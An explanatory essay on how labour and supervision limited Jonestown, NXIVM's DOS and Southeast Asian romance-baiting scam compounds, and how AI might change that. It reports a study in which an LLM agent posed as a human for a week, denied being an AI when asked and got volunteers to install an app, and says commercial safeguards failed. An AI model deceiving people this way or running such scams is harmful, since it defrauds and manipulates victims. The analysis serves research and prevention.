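Members also reported on one another to Jones, whom they called Dad. They wrote him letters confessing their own faults and naming people who had complained, and at meetings they accused each other in front of him. Someone who had doubts could not safely mention them to a friend or even a spouse, so members might never learn that others had the same doubts.

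All this information still had to reach Jones. Michael Prokes, a Temple spokesman who said he had originally been an informant, recalled that Jones was "up at all hours, calling people on the phone, consulting, reading reports". Prokes disliked Jones at the time and so had little reason to flatter him, but he says in *Michael Prokes’ Additional Statement* that nobody worked harder. Delegation let Jones find out much more, but it gave him no more hours to read it all.

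### One voice for a thousand people

In 1974 the Temple began building Jonestown, a farming settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Most of the settlers arrived in 1977, around the time the magazine *New West* published defectors' accounts of beatings and fake healings. By the end of that year about 1,000 people lived there, most of them African American, according to CDAMM's *Jim Jones, Jonestown, and the Peoples Temple of the Disciples of Christ*.

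Jones addressed Jonestown's residents over loudspeakers, for an average of six hours a day according to an affidavit by Deborah Layton, an aide who escaped in May 1978. With up to 1,000 people listening, six hours of his time took up as many as 6,000 hours of theirs. He couldn't monitor residents through the loudspeakers, so he still depended on informers and on staff who read the mail. The Concerned Relatives, a group of defectors and members' families, complained in April 1978 that the Temple was censoring every letter in or out.

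If each resident sent or received one letter a week, and each letter took five minutes to read, censorship on that scale would have taken about 83 hours a week, or two people working full time. A settlement with hundreds of unpaid adults could easily spare them. Jones was more likely to be limited by his health and by a shortage of people he could trust than by a lack of ordinary labour.

By 1978 Jones was taking large amounts of amphetamines and barbiturates, and his speech is slurred on many of the Temple's recordings. Unlike a lone swindler's exhaustion, his decline protected nobody, because his aides kept the settlement running, the residents could not leave, and he still made the most important decisions.

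### Why defectors could not help the people inside

Some of the Temple's defectors were very well informed. Tim Stoen, who had been Jones's lawyer, left in 1977 and became a leader of the Concerned Relatives. Layton had worked closely with Jones for years. Terri Buford left a few weeks before the end. Mark Lane wrote in *Strongest Poison* that she had ranked second only to Jones, but he was her lawyer and may have exaggerated her importance. Former members' accounts can be one-sided, as Barker complained about the evidence of former Moonies, but the religious studies scholar Rebecca Moore drew on both defectors and loyalists for her history, *Understanding Jonestown and Peoples Temple*.

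The defectors could talk to newspapers and officials, but could hardly reach the people they wanted to help. Jonestown was miles from the nearest airstrip, and the Temple held the residents' passports. American consular officials visited several times and spoke to residents in private, but no resident said they wanted to leave. Anyone who said so would have had to trust a stranger, and might then have had to stay behind among people who informed on each other. Jones told residents over the loudspeakers that the defectors were part of a conspiracy against the settlement, so each new defection seemed to confirm his claim.

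The Concerned Relatives persuaded Leo Ryan, a congressman from California, to investigate. He reached Jonestown on 17 November 1978 with several journalists and relatives. A resident slipped one of the journalists a note asking for help, and by the next afternoon about fifteen people had asked to leave with Ryan. That was less than 2 percent of the settlement, but Jones treated it as a catastrophe. Temple gunmen followed the party to the airstrip and killed Ryan, three journalists and one of the departing members.

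Jones told the remaining residents that soldiers would come for them and their children, and that they should die first. Over 900 people died that day, most of them from cyanide, and about 300 of the dead were children. Survivors and historians still disagree about how many of the adults chose to die, because armed guards were present.

Jones relied on followers for this too. A doctor and nurses prepared the poison and gave it out, while others stood guard. His need for accomplices would have saved lives if enough of them had refused, but they obeyed. One resident, Christine Miller, argued with Jones in front of the assembly, and other members can be heard on a recording shouting her down.

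### The pyramid inside NXIVM

Raniere founded NXIVM (pronounced NEX-ee-um), a self-help company based in Albany, New York, and his followers called him Vanguard. Meier (2017) reported in the New York Times article *Inside the secretive cult where women must give naked photos* that about 16,000 people had taken its courses by 2017. Most took a few workshops and went back to their lives, but others gave up careers and families to follow Raniere.

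In 2015 Raniere created a secret group called DOS within NXIVM. In *United States v. Raniere* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit describes it as a pyramid with Raniere at the top. Below him were women called "first-line masters", who each recruited and commanded other women, called "slaves". The slaves were supposed to recruit slaves of their own. Recruits were told that DOS was for women only and did not know that Raniere ran it.

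Before a woman could learn what the group was, she had to hand over "collateral", material that would ruin her or someone close to her if it came out. It could be a sexually explicit video, a false accusation against her father or the right to some of her property. After joining, she learned that she had to provide more every month. The FBI agent Lever (2018) writes in *Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Arrest Warrant*, the sworn complaint that led to Raniere's arrest, that members kept providing collateral partly because they feared that what they had already given would be released.

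Each slave owed her master about an hour of unpaid work a week. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Lauren Salzman, et al* (2021) quotes the arithmetic that Raniere taught his first-line masters. A master with six slaves, each of whom had six more, would receive about 40 hours of work a week for life (6 + 36 = 42). The same structure would have greatly reduced the supervision Raniere had to do. If every master had six slaves, he would deal with only six people himself, even if the group grew to eight levels and about two million people. According to Ortega and Lipson's *Lauren Salzman testimony*, Salzman, one of the first-line masters, testified that he imagined thousands or even millions of members. There were probably only a few dozen. Prosecutors estimated that he had had more than fifty slaves under him, according to Rolling Stone's *NXIVM*.

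He also wanted Salzman to increase her group from six to 100, according to Gothamist's *Nxivm Lieutenant Lauren Salzman Testifies About Naked Lectures, Keith Raniere Dungeon*. That would have defeated the purpose of the pyramid, because a master who gives each slave ten minutes a day needs one hour for six slaves and nearly 17 hours for 100.

### Sixty seconds to reply

Slaves had to text their masters every morning and night and take part in "readiness" drills. In Salzman's account, reported in BuzzFeed News' *A High-Ranking Member Of The Alleged Sex Cult NXIVM*, Raniere would text a question mark to a group chat of senior members, who then had 60 seconds to alert their slaves, collect the replies and report back to him. He could check on everyone in the pyramid by sending one text. According to Lever, the drills could come at any time of the day or night and contributed to severe sleep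 deprivation.

Raniere did not need to punish every woman who failed to answer, because a slave's failure also counted against her master. One master told her slaves that if they did badly, her own master might paddle her or lock her in a cage. A slave who wanted to ignore her phone therefore had to consider that a woman she probably liked might be punished for it.

The people running this system made mistakes. Raniere also ran drills for a men's organisation connected with NXIVM, sometimes at the same time, and Salzman said the resulting chaos made DOS hard to keep secret. The masters also had to keep their lies consistent. Allison Mack, an actress and first-line master, told a slave known in court as Jay that her special assignment was to "seduce" Raniere. Until then, Jay had not suspected that Raniere was involved. She asked whether he knew about DOS, and Mack said no. Jay refused the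 assignment and left.

Judging people through intermediaries could also have cruel results. Starting in 2010, before DOS existed, Raniere had a young woman called Daniela confined to a room for nearly two years. Salzman visited Daniela on his behalf and reported on her progress, but had no authority to let her out. Raniere frequently replied that Daniela was manipulating Salzman and needed longer.

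### How the first departures led to more

Under the simple leak formula, if fifty members each have a 5 percent chance of talking in a given year, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. Raniere used collateral to try to lower each member's chance of talking, but even at 1 percent, the chance of a leak would be 39 percent a year. DOS stayed largely secret for about two years.

In about May 2017 a high-ranking member left publicly, and others followed. Sarah Edmondson, who had helped to start NXIVM's Vancouver centre, had expected a small tattoo but was branded with a cauterising pen. Her husband, also a member, confronted an official about it while his phone recorded in his pocket. A few days later a businessman in a legal fight with NXIVM's main financial backers published the story on his website.

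Each departure made the next one easier. A member known as Nicole began to think she could leave after others had left and, as far as she knew, no one had released their collateral. Suppose a member is at first 90 percent sure that the leaders publish collateral after half of all departures, and sees a 10 percent chance that they are bluffing and never publish it. After four women leave and nothing is published, Bayes' rule lowers the 90 percent to 36, and her estimate of the risk to herself falls from 45 percent to 18. The leaders could have stopped this by publishing something, but that would have proved that the blackmail was real.

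The threat did not disappear altogether. When Nicole left, she felt safe only as long as she didn't speak about DOS. Before Jay left, she protected herself by copying other members' collateral from a Dropbox account so that she could threaten them in return. The masters had gathered the collateral in one place to control fifty women, which made it easy for one of those women to copy.

Raniere's people ordered slaves to delete messages and online documents. Late one night, two members who were thinking of leaving met in secret and showed each other their phones to prove that neither was recording.

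### The masters as witnesses

Speaking out did not work immediately. A state police investigator told Edmondson and two other women that the police would not pursue their complaint because the women had consented. After the *Times* published its report in October 2017, the FBI investigated, and by the following February it had interviewed eight victims and many other witnesses. It had also served a warrant on Yahoo for Raniere's email account, and the company handed over the contents 13 days later. The account contained a letter in which a first-line master called herself his slave and listed the collateral she had given him.

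The people closest to Raniere could supply evidence that ordinary members could not. Salzman had known him for decades, and prosecutors told the judge that she described crimes in which he "had taken great pains to conceal his role". She testified about DOS and about Daniela's confinement. Mack did not testify, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Allison Mack* (2021) says she gave prosecutors a recording they had not known about. In it Raniere plans the branding ceremony and says a woman should ask for the brand before the others hold her down, "so it doesn't seem like they are being coerced". He had repeatedly denied any such role. Mark Vicente, a filmmaker and former senior member, had altered videotapes for a lawsuit at Raniere's direction, and he admitted in court to altering them.

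Salzman and Mack both hoped for shorter sentences, and prosecutors had good reason to praise witnesses who had helped them win. But the recording and Raniere's own messages supported what they said. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in a separate order that his WhatsApp messages were properly admitted as evidence, partly because they were relevant to whether he had designed DOS.

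The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* accused Raniere's inner circle of gathering sensitive information about members to control them. Raniere was careful about which secrets he accepted. Salzman first offered as collateral the story of how associates had given a member Valium during a breakdown instead of getting her proper care. Ortega and Lipson report that DOS rejected it because it also implicated Raniere. A secret that could damage them both gave each a hold over the other. By 2019 Salzman knew many such secrets anyway, because Raniere had relied on her for so much.

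Raniere's five co-defendants all pleaded guilty. The jury convicted him on every count in June 2019, and he is serving 120 years. He lost his main appeal in 2022 and another in 2025, when the court found no new evidence for his claim that the government had planted files on a hard drive (Bloomberg Law, *NXIVM Leader Raniere’s Sex-Trafficking Convictions Affirmed Anew*, 2025). His lawyers then took that claim to the Supreme Court (Sullivan and Blum, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

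Nicole and Jay could have testified against somebody even if DOS had had no masters, but the masters added proof that Raniere was behind DOS. Jones's former aides knew as much about him as Salzman knew about Raniere. The main difference between the two groups was where the other members lived. Nicole had a home in Brooklyn, and Jay flew back to Los Angeles for acting jobs. Both could see that other women had left and were all right, while nobody in Jonestown could have learned that Layton was all right after leaving.

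### When the leader's attention is a reward

A leader can make up for his lack of time by delegating, but that lack can also strengthen his hold over followers, because they compete for the little time he has. Judge Garaufis's *Sentencing Memorandum* (2020) quotes a message in which Raniere told a woman called Camila to be happy whenever she was with him "because my time means that much".

Salzman's recruitment was similar. In January 2017 Raniere told her he wanted a closer relationship with her. She said she would do anything, and became a first-line master. Masters who brought in enough slaves qualified for a "special position" and privileges from Raniere. Nicole testified that Raniere was the most important relationship in Mack's life, so she had to make a good impression on him for Mack's sake. If Raniere had spent an hour a day with every woman who wanted it, he would have had much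 less to offer Mack and Salzman for their work.

This explains Raniere's hold over the inner circle better than his hold over everyone else. New slaves didn't know he was involved, so they could not have joined to win his attention, and fear of exposure better explains why they stayed. Even Camila had strong reasons to obey him besides any wish for his company, because he had begun to abuse her when she was 15 and had told her to overstay her visa.

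Where a leader's attention does work as a reward, having unlimited time could help or hinder him. With unlimited time, Raniere could have supervised every slave himself, but the masters would have had less reason to recruit them because his attention would no longer have been scarce. Chatbots that imitate gurus may have the same disadvantage, since they will talk to anyone at any hour. A leader could avoid this problem by having software do the supervising and keeping his own visits rare.

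### If software had done the watching

Neither leader had software that could supervise people or write to them personally, so we can only infer its likely effect. The drills would have been the easiest part to automate. A program could send the question mark, record who was late and write a reproach to each woman. It could also check the food diaries that some slaves had to keep. Each of Squire's simulated conversations cost 1.5 cents, so at that rate a daily conversation with each of fifty women would cost 75 cents a day. Raniere could have got much closer to the thousands of members he wanted without giving any master more women than she could handle.

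Replacing the first-line masters would have removed few possible witnesses, because the slaves were witnesses too, but it would have changed what the slaves knew. Without Salzman and Mack, Nicole could have described the orders that came to her phone but might not have known who was behind them. Prosecutors would have had to prove who was behind them from records.

There would probably have been more of those. A program that supervises people needs instructions, and Raniere's instructions to it could have been as damaging as Mack's recording. It would also have kept a log of each woman's replies, failures and collateral. If it had run on a company's servers, investigators could have gotten a warrant, as they did with Yahoo. If Raniere had run it on his own computer, he could have wiped it as soon as someone left, but the messages would still have been on fifty phones. He would also have needed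 somebody to maintain it, and that person could have copied everything, as Jay copied the Dropbox files.

In Jonestown, an AI program would have saved little labour, since two people were enough to read the mail. It might have been more useful for hiding what was happening, by imitating Jones's voice when he was too drugged to speak clearly and writing cheerful letters home in each resident's style. Some of the families who became Concerned Relatives might then have worried less, or started worrying later.

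Much of the harm would still have required people. Edmondson agreed to join DOS because she admired Salzman and considered her a close friend, and it would have been hard for a program to replace a friend she had known for ten years. A program also could not have branded her or kept Daniela in a room. Jones would still have needed gunmen at the airstrip and nurses to give out the poison.

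## Romance-baiting scams: forced labour, AI tools and what automation leaves undone

The syndicates that run scam compounds in Southeast Asia use guards, debts and beatings to hold far more people than the few dozen women Raniere held with blackmail. A compound is a guarded site, sometimes a converted casino or apartment block, where workers spend their days texting strangers. As many as 300,000 people work in these compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). Many of them answered fake advertisements for well-paid jobs.

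Romance-baiting is one of the most damaging scams they run. The scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text, then steers the victim into a fake investment. The scam is better known as pig butchering, a name some researchers avoid because they find it dehumanising.

Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, thought he was flying to Bangkok for a customer service job. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), he says that men abducted him at the airport and took him over the border to KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, where he spent four months. PCIJ (2025), a Philippine centre for investigative journalism, reports that "Jaclyn", a former security guard, worked in a team of ten that had to take at least 20 million pesos (about $340,000) a month from victims. When the team fell short, their captors made them run laps in the midday sun or squat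 until they collapsed, and sometimes beat Jaclyn with a pipe. She was rescued after two years.

Forced labour lets scam operators avoid several limits on capacity at once. The Denver crews had to give every helper a share of the takings, but captives have to accept whatever they are given. They can't quit when they are bored or ashamed, and they can't easily tell anyone outside what they have seen.

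### How a compound divides the work

The most detailed description comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had done the low-level work, most of them after traffickers had sold or tricked them into it. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found many interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so people who were still trapped, or who were content with the work, are probably underrepresented.

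They divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

The hook is the first contact, often a text supposedly sent to the wrong number, or a message from a dating profile. In the first few conversations, the worker must find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether to continue with the target.

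The trust-building stage, called the line, takes weeks or months of daily messages. The worker copies the target's interests and values and brings up investments only gradually. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Her bosses chose that trade because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it and because it made her seem not to need anyone's money.

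In the extraction stage, called the sinker, a senior specialist takes over the conversation and gets the victim to put money into a fake trading site, which shows large profits. The victim can often withdraw a small sum at first, which works like the Denver crews' convincer. When the victim later tries to withdraw more, the scammers invent fees or claim the account is frozen, as excuses to ask for more money. The site itself is cheap. One worker had heard that a copy, with source code, sold online for a little over $200.

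In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff, or around 260, worked on the first two stages. The remaining 40 or so handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. The paper's abstract applies the 87 percent figure to scam labour in general, but it comes from this one division.

Scripts allow compounds to use workers who aren't naturally charming. A Malaysian survivor recalled that "we just had to copy and paste", although the training also covered how to give a target "emotional value" and use a personality test on him. Compounds still prefer workers with some education, and recruiters look for people who speak English well, many of them with degrees, as Amy Pope, the head of the UN's migration agency, told reporters in July 2026 (PBS).

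With scripts, one worker can court many people at once. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He played Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean, and had four days to make each victim fall in love with her. According to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), he chatted with more than 100 people at the same time on a typical shift, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. If his day lasted 16 hours, the length reported in *Inside the compounds of Asia’s $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, 2025), he had less than ten minutes a day for each person. By comparison, a guest at a Unification Church workshop might have had a member's company for 14 hours a day.

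Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, or roughly 100 new people an hour. At that rate, nearly all of them can have received only an opening message.

### Who gets dropped

Even a compound with hundreds of captives doesn't have enough time to build trust with every target, so the workers sort them. Gressel and colleagues found that workers look for money and for signs that a person is easy to manipulate, such as loneliness, eagerness and quick replies. They drop people who have little money, answer rarely, keep expressing doubts or don't warm to the persona.

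Workers in a scam compound sort likely victims from other people during the conversation, so they spend some time on everyone who answers. That time is a hidden safeguard for the public. The scammers Herley describes do the sorting with an implausible letter, which puts off people unlikely to fall for the scam before any conversation begins.

The people workers drop are safe for different reasons. In the profit formula, a poor target has a low G, because there is little to take. A target with persistent doubts has a low q, because he will probably never pay. Someone who replies once a week may be rich and trusting, but he takes up one of a worker's slots for months, which adds to the cost C(N). If conversation became cheaper, slow repliers would be the first of these groups to be at risk.

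Sorting also makes things worse for the lonely people with savings who pass it, because workers give them the time they would otherwise have wasted on sceptics.

### What the workers used ChatGPT for

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked the insiders they interviewed about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to rewrite rough drafts in a chosen style (such as that of an "upper-class professional"), to translate, and to draft replies after pasting in the victim's messages. Thirty of the 34 reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear that the Chinese government was watching.

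Translation software removed a limit that had protected people who spoke only less common languages. Koorimannil's targets came from at least 17 countries and included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan. Without the software, a compound would have needed a captive who could write in a language the tailor understood.

Fewer than 35 percent of the 34 insiders described anything closer to automation, such as software that wrote varied opening messages, or trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. No insider reported a program that ran the whole trust-building stage, let alone the whole scam. The insiders said this was because using trafficked workers still cost less than paying an AI company for each message.

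Another possible explanation is that programs were not good enough at it. Gressel and colleagues tested this.

### A week of texting

The researchers recruited volunteers, mostly from a university and its networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Of the 32 who started, 22 finished. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days and had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both were people. One was a person from the university who had received six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on two commercial LLMs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

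Both partners followed an agenda that the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks, but they kept the conversation platonic. The program saved daily summaries of the chats for use in later ones. It also made typing errors, waited before replying, went offline at night and messaged first if the volunteer had been silent for a long time. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted this. Some volunteers suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them found reasons to dismiss their suspicion. One asked outright and believed the partner, who said he was typing between work projects.

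On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46 percent of the volunteers did so for the program and 18 percent for the human partners, or about 10 people and 4 people. Volunteers also scored the program higher on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 7 times in 1,000 if there were no real difference). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The gap in how reliable the partners seemed could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

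The gap in app installations is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Each volunteer had both partners, so the comparison depends on the people who installed only one app. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the program's, six installed only the program's and nobody installed only the human's. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 3 percent of the time. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four, and chance would produce one that uneven about 18 percent of the time.

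The human partners also recommended a different app from the one the program recommended, and used a different pretext. Theirs was a puzzle app and the program's was a productivity app, which people with university degrees may have found more useful. Nobody risked any money, and the volunteers knew they were in a university study, which gave them a good reason to trust an app suggested by a stranger.

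Gressel and colleagues note that their human partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice and fear of punishment, so a professional might have done better. But Koorimannil had less than ten minutes a day for each person, and the university's partners could probably give each volunteer more. The daily quota of 15 minutes also meant that neither partner had to work to keep people talking, which is a large part of a scammer's job. A week is short for a scam that can last months.

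The volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the program. One called it "a very good listener" and another found its company "almost addictive". The program may have been better at conversation, or it may just have been available whenever someone felt like talking. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either advantage would be useful to a syndicate.

The experiment is good evidence that a 2025 model could keep up a false friendship for a week with educated adults who didn't know it was an AI. It doesn't show convincingly that the model did this better than a working scammer, but a cheap enough program could be worth using even if it were no better.

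After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, but guessing would have been right only half the time, so the volunteers must have noticed real differences. A warning beforehand might therefore have helped them, although a real victim has no second partner to compare with the first.

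AI companies' built-in safeguards failed, including rules that a model should admit to being an AI. Commercial filters for harmful content also failed, because most of the conversation in a romance-baiting scam is friendly and looks harmless.

### Are programs still more expensive than captives?

The insiders' claim about cost was plausible in early 2025 but is probably wrong now. Organised crime groups pay specialised traffickers between $500 and $7,000 for each worker, according to Global Issues' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026). If a syndicate pays $7,000, keeps the worker for a year and spends $400 a month on food, lodging and guards, the total is about $1,000 a month, or $10 a month for each of 100 simultaneous conversations. Each of Squire's simulated furniture sales cost 1.5 cents, so $10 would buy about 670 of them, or 22 a day. A program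 that must remember weeks of chat costs more per message than one selling patio furniture, but it could cost much more and still stay under $10 a month per conversation.

Syndicates may still be slow to replace captives with programs. They have already paid for the buildings and the people, so replacing a captive saves only his upkeep, which is $4 a month per conversation in this example. A program would be more attractive to someone starting a new operation, who hasn't made that investment. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime and justice research institute, notes that syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools as a service. The first fully automated romance-baiting may therefore come from small groups that never had a compound.

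Cheap labour also makes wasting scammers' time less effective. Lacsina, in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, reports that decoy programs have held 2.5 million fake conversations. Those 17 years would come to half an hour each if spread over 300,000 compound workers.

### What had changed by late 2026

If programs had largely replaced the workers, traffickers would have had less reason to supply new ones. Pope said in July 2026 that her agency was seeing many more cases, with victims from over 80 countries, which suggests that syndicates still wanted people. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the agency mostly learns of victims after they get out, and recent raids on compounds had freed many people. The UN drugs and crime office found that the number of men whom authorities identified as trafficking victims rose by 62 percent between 2019 and 2024, partly because of forced scam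 work, but those figures end too early to show the effect of AI.

Eric Huber, who investigates fraud for TD Bank, demonstrated some of the syndicates' software at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks each victim from first message to final payment, and a program called Editone that drafts replies to suit the victim's profile and the worker's false persona. Huber said that these tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate it.

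Supervision is also becoming easier. Scammers have used American models, mainly ChatGPT and Gemini, to build software that lets them work in dozens of languages and monitor their workers, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *How US tech is being used globally to scam Americans of billions*. Compounds that monitor their captives this way may need fewer guards.

INTERPOL (2026) states that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods and that AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud campaigns. INTERPOL doesn't explain in its announcement how it calculated this figure or what it counted as AI-enhanced. The ability of agents to run entire campaigns also doesn't show that many criminals use them this way.

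The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. Victims reported $893 million of losses in 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, as PPC Land reports, out of $20.877 billion in 1,008,597 complaints. That is 4.3 percent of the money and 2.2 percent of the complaints. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, but all investment fraud came to $8.648 billion, so victims mentioned AI in only about 7 percent of it by value. (Most romance-baiting presumably falls under investment fraud. The separate category for confidence and romance scams came to $929 million, according to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre.)

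These figures are a poor measure of how much scammers use AI, because they include only the use that victims recognised and reported (SecureWorld's *FBI*). The FBI says they may be too low (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). All 34 of Gressel's insiders used ChatGPT every day, and hardly any of their victims can have known. There may also be a smaller overcount, if some complaints mention AI only because the fake investment supposedly used an AI trading system.

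The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. Investment fraud, which tends to involve large sums whether or not anyone uses AI, makes up 71 percent of the AI losses but 41 percent of all losses, so the gap doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer takes.

### What an account ban can do

AI companies forbid fraud in their terms of service and can close the accounts of people who commit it. The Associated Press's findings raise doubts about how often technology companies enforce such terms. A ban is only a minor disruption for a compound whose workers write their own messages and use ChatGPT to improve them, because a banned worker can open another account or write in worse English for a day. Syndicates already pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a dating profile, so they could probably afford to replace a chatbot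 account.

A ban by an AI company would disrupt an automated operation more than one staffed by people. If one account ran 10,000 conversations, closing it would stop them all at once, and some victims would become suspicious. But the company would first have to notice the scam, and it might see only affectionate chat, because a person asks for the money elsewhere. A syndicate can also avoid the risk of a ban by running a downloadable model on its own computers. Some of the downloadable models that complied in Squire's test are Chinese, but the bosses have less reason to fear surveillance from a model that sends no data to its developer.

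### The work that senior staff keep

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers who have won a victim's trust always hand the victim over to senior staff, who then take the money. This stage is short, but a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The senior staff have to improvise when the victim hesitates and coordinate with whoever runs the fake trading site. The researchers expect people to keep this job even after programs have taken over the texting. They were judging the models of 2025, however, and in Squire's later test, models collected small payments without help.

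As long as specialists have to extract the money themselves, their number limits the number of victims. Suppose ten of the 40 senior people in a division do this work, and each can handle 15 victims a month. The division can rob 150 people a month, however many a program befriends. If the program brings in 1,500 trusting people instead of 150, the specialists will pick the richest 150, so the average loss rises while the number of victims stays the same.

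People who are slow or doubtful would therefore lose their protection, while people with small savings would keep some of theirs. A program can wait three months for a cautious widow with $400,000 to start replying daily, at very little cost to the syndicate. A man with $500 would still not be worth a specialist's afternoon, at least until the syndicate lets a program handle small accounts by itself.

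### Getting the money out

A thief who has persuaded a victim or stolen a password still has to receive the money in a way that nobody can reverse. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that this step was the bottleneck in online bank theft.

The reasoning starts from Regulation E, an American rule that limits a consumer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50. If anyone with a password could send money out of an account untraceably and irreversibly, a dishonest customer could send her savings to a second account of her own, report a theft and have the bank repay her. Banks can't allow this, so they must have made such transfers hard, and a thief with a stolen password faces the same obstacle.

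The thief gets round this by sending the money through a mule's account. Mules often believe they have found a job working from home. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the stolen account to the mule, who keeps $900 and wires him $8,100. The bank can reverse the first transfer but not the second, because the mule appeared in person and signed for it.

| | Before the theft comes to light | After the bank reverses the transfer |
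|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The mule ends up bearing the loss, or the mule's bank does if the mule can't pay. Each mule is usually good for only one transfer, so thieves keep needing new ones. Criminals were offering stolen bank logins for 5 percent or less of the money in the account, which makes sense only if emptying the account was the hard part. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days. To use them all at that rate, its owners would have needed about 300,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley, in *Phishing and Money Mules*, conclude that a small drop in password theft would not reduce fraud, since thieves already had more passwords than they could use.

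The evidence is old and partly indirect. The prices are anonymous sellers' asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley note that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. But the argument from Regulation E doesn't depend on those prices. If that argument applied to romance-baiting, using a program to befriend ten times as many people would add little to the takings, because the syndicate would run out of money mules.

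Romance-baiting avoids much of the problem because victims send the money themselves. A victim can go to the bank, sign the form and assure the clerk that everything is fine, whereas the thief needed a mule to do this. The bank also has less reason to refund the victim, because Regulation E covers unauthorised transfers.

Cryptocurrency makes the money even easier to move, because no bank stands between sender and receiver to reverse a payment. According to ASIS International, 72 percent of the investment frauds reported to the FBI for 2025 involved cryptocurrency, as did $7.2 billion of the losses. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, so a shortage of ways to move money evidently didn't keep the business small.

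Syndicates still have to turn the cryptocurrency into money they can spend. INTERPOL reports that they increasingly work with specialised money-laundering groups, and *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) describes crime groups that share financial infrastructure. A few launderers who serve many syndicates are more efficient than thousands of confused mules, but if police shut one down, they would hurt many syndicates at once.

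Investigators can also warn victims before they have sent all their money. Since 2024 the FBI has identified and warned more than 8,000 people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams, and it estimates that this saved them over $500 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $62,500 a person, although the figure depends on a guess about how much more each would have paid. Such a warning works equally well whether a forced labourer or an AI program wrote the messages.

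### The workers as witnesses

Nearly everything known about the inside of the compounds comes from people who worked there. The Associated Press and the television programme *Frontline* based their investigation on tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with three dozen current and former scammers, according to the AP's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. Trafficking survivors sketched floor plans for Gressel and colleagues.

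A syndicate that replaced its texting staff with software would lose most of these potential witnesses. Under the simple leak formula, if each person has a 0.5 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks that year is 78 percent for a division of 300 and 18 percent for the 40 senior staff. The real difference is probably larger, because a captive who gets out has strong reasons to talk, while a manager shares in the profits and would be confessing to serious crimes.

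Scam compounds are also vulnerable because they can be raided. In November 2025 a rebel group, the Karen National Union, stormed a compound called Shunda Park and handed 604 phones, bank cards, computers and other items to the Thai authorities, PBS reports. Meanwhile, Myanmar's state television was showing a steamroller crushing scammers' computers, which probably destroyed evidence. Raids alone don't end the business. After the army raided KK Park, one of around 30 compounds along the Thai border, thousands of workers scattered to other scam companies, and job advertisements for them filled Telegram, according to Frontline. An automated operation could move without rehiring anyone.

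Automation would also spare people great suffering. The United Nations' *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026) lists torture, sexual abuse, forced abortions and solitary confinement. The evidence survivors provide could never justify continuing these abuses, but it includes accounts of border officials who helped the recruiters and police who extorted money from survivors. The Denver ring also depended on corrupt police, but a program that only writes messages would have no contact with them.

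Some records would remain, as they would have if Raniere had used software. But the victims could describe only Ella, so investigators would have to find the computers or persuade one of the managers to talk.

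## Persuasion experiments: what more time and more tailoring achieve

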